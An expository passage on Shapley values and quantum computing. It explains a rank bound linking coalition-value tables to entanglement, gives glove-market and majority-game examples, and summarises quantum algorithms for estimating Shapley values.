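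Katar's main result concerns two groups of players, L and R. The coalition values form a table with a row for every subset of L and a column for every subset of R. The table's rank, the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others, measures entanglement between the two groups of qubits, with rank 1 meaning none. A second table, laid out the same way, contains only the dividends of coalitions with members in both groups. As in the proof of Shapley's theorem, a coalition's dividend is the part of its value that smaller coalitions inside it do not account for. If the second table has rank r, the first has rank between r and r + 2. So the entanglement, measured by rank, is within two of the number of independent patterns of interaction between the groups.

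The proof is short. Each player's part in the conversion from dividends to values is a reversible operation on that player's qubit, so the conversion leaves the rank unchanged. The dividends of coalitions that lie entirely within one group fill a single row and a single column of the table, so adding them can raise the rank by at most two.

The margin of two matters a great deal in small games. For the glove market with player 1 on one side and players 2 and 3 on the other, the table is

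| | Nobody | Player 2 | Player 3 | Players 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Its rank is 1, so player 1's qubit is not entangled with the others, even though no one in this market can earn anything without player 1. Three players who are worth 10, 20 and 30 alone and gain nothing by cooperating have a table of rank 2. Giving player 2 a fixed payment of 1 before trading also raises the glove market's rank to 2, although the payment does not affect the bargaining. The second table is the better guide because fixed payments do not change the dividends of coalitions with more than one member.

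The result is more informative in larger games, such as a twelve-player majority game that requires seven votes. In that game, 1,586 of the 4,096 dividends are nonzero, so even a list of only those would be long. But if we put the players in a line and cut it at any point, the rank is at most 6. We can store a game with low ranks in compressed form and compute its Shapley value exactly from that form. Katar is interested in this because explanations of language models often treat the words of a prompt as players. The value tables of six such models had moderate ranks on twelve-word sentences.

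Quantum algorithms can also reduce the work of estimating Shapley values. The usual method samples coalitions at random, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. Burge, Barbeau and Garcia-Alfaro (2024), in *A Shapley Value Estimation Speedup for Efficient Explainable Quantum AI*, instead prepare a superposition of all the coalitions that a player could join, weighted as in Shapley's formula, and estimate the player's average contribution from it. In favourable cases, halving the error then takes only about twice as many evaluations. *QGShap* (2025) uses the same algorithm to explain the predictions of neural networks that work on graphs. These algorithms can reduce the computation without changing the game. In Burge and colleagues' introductory example, three friends with 3, 2 and 1 votes need 4 to choose a restaurant. This is the same game as the glove market, with the same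 Shapley values.
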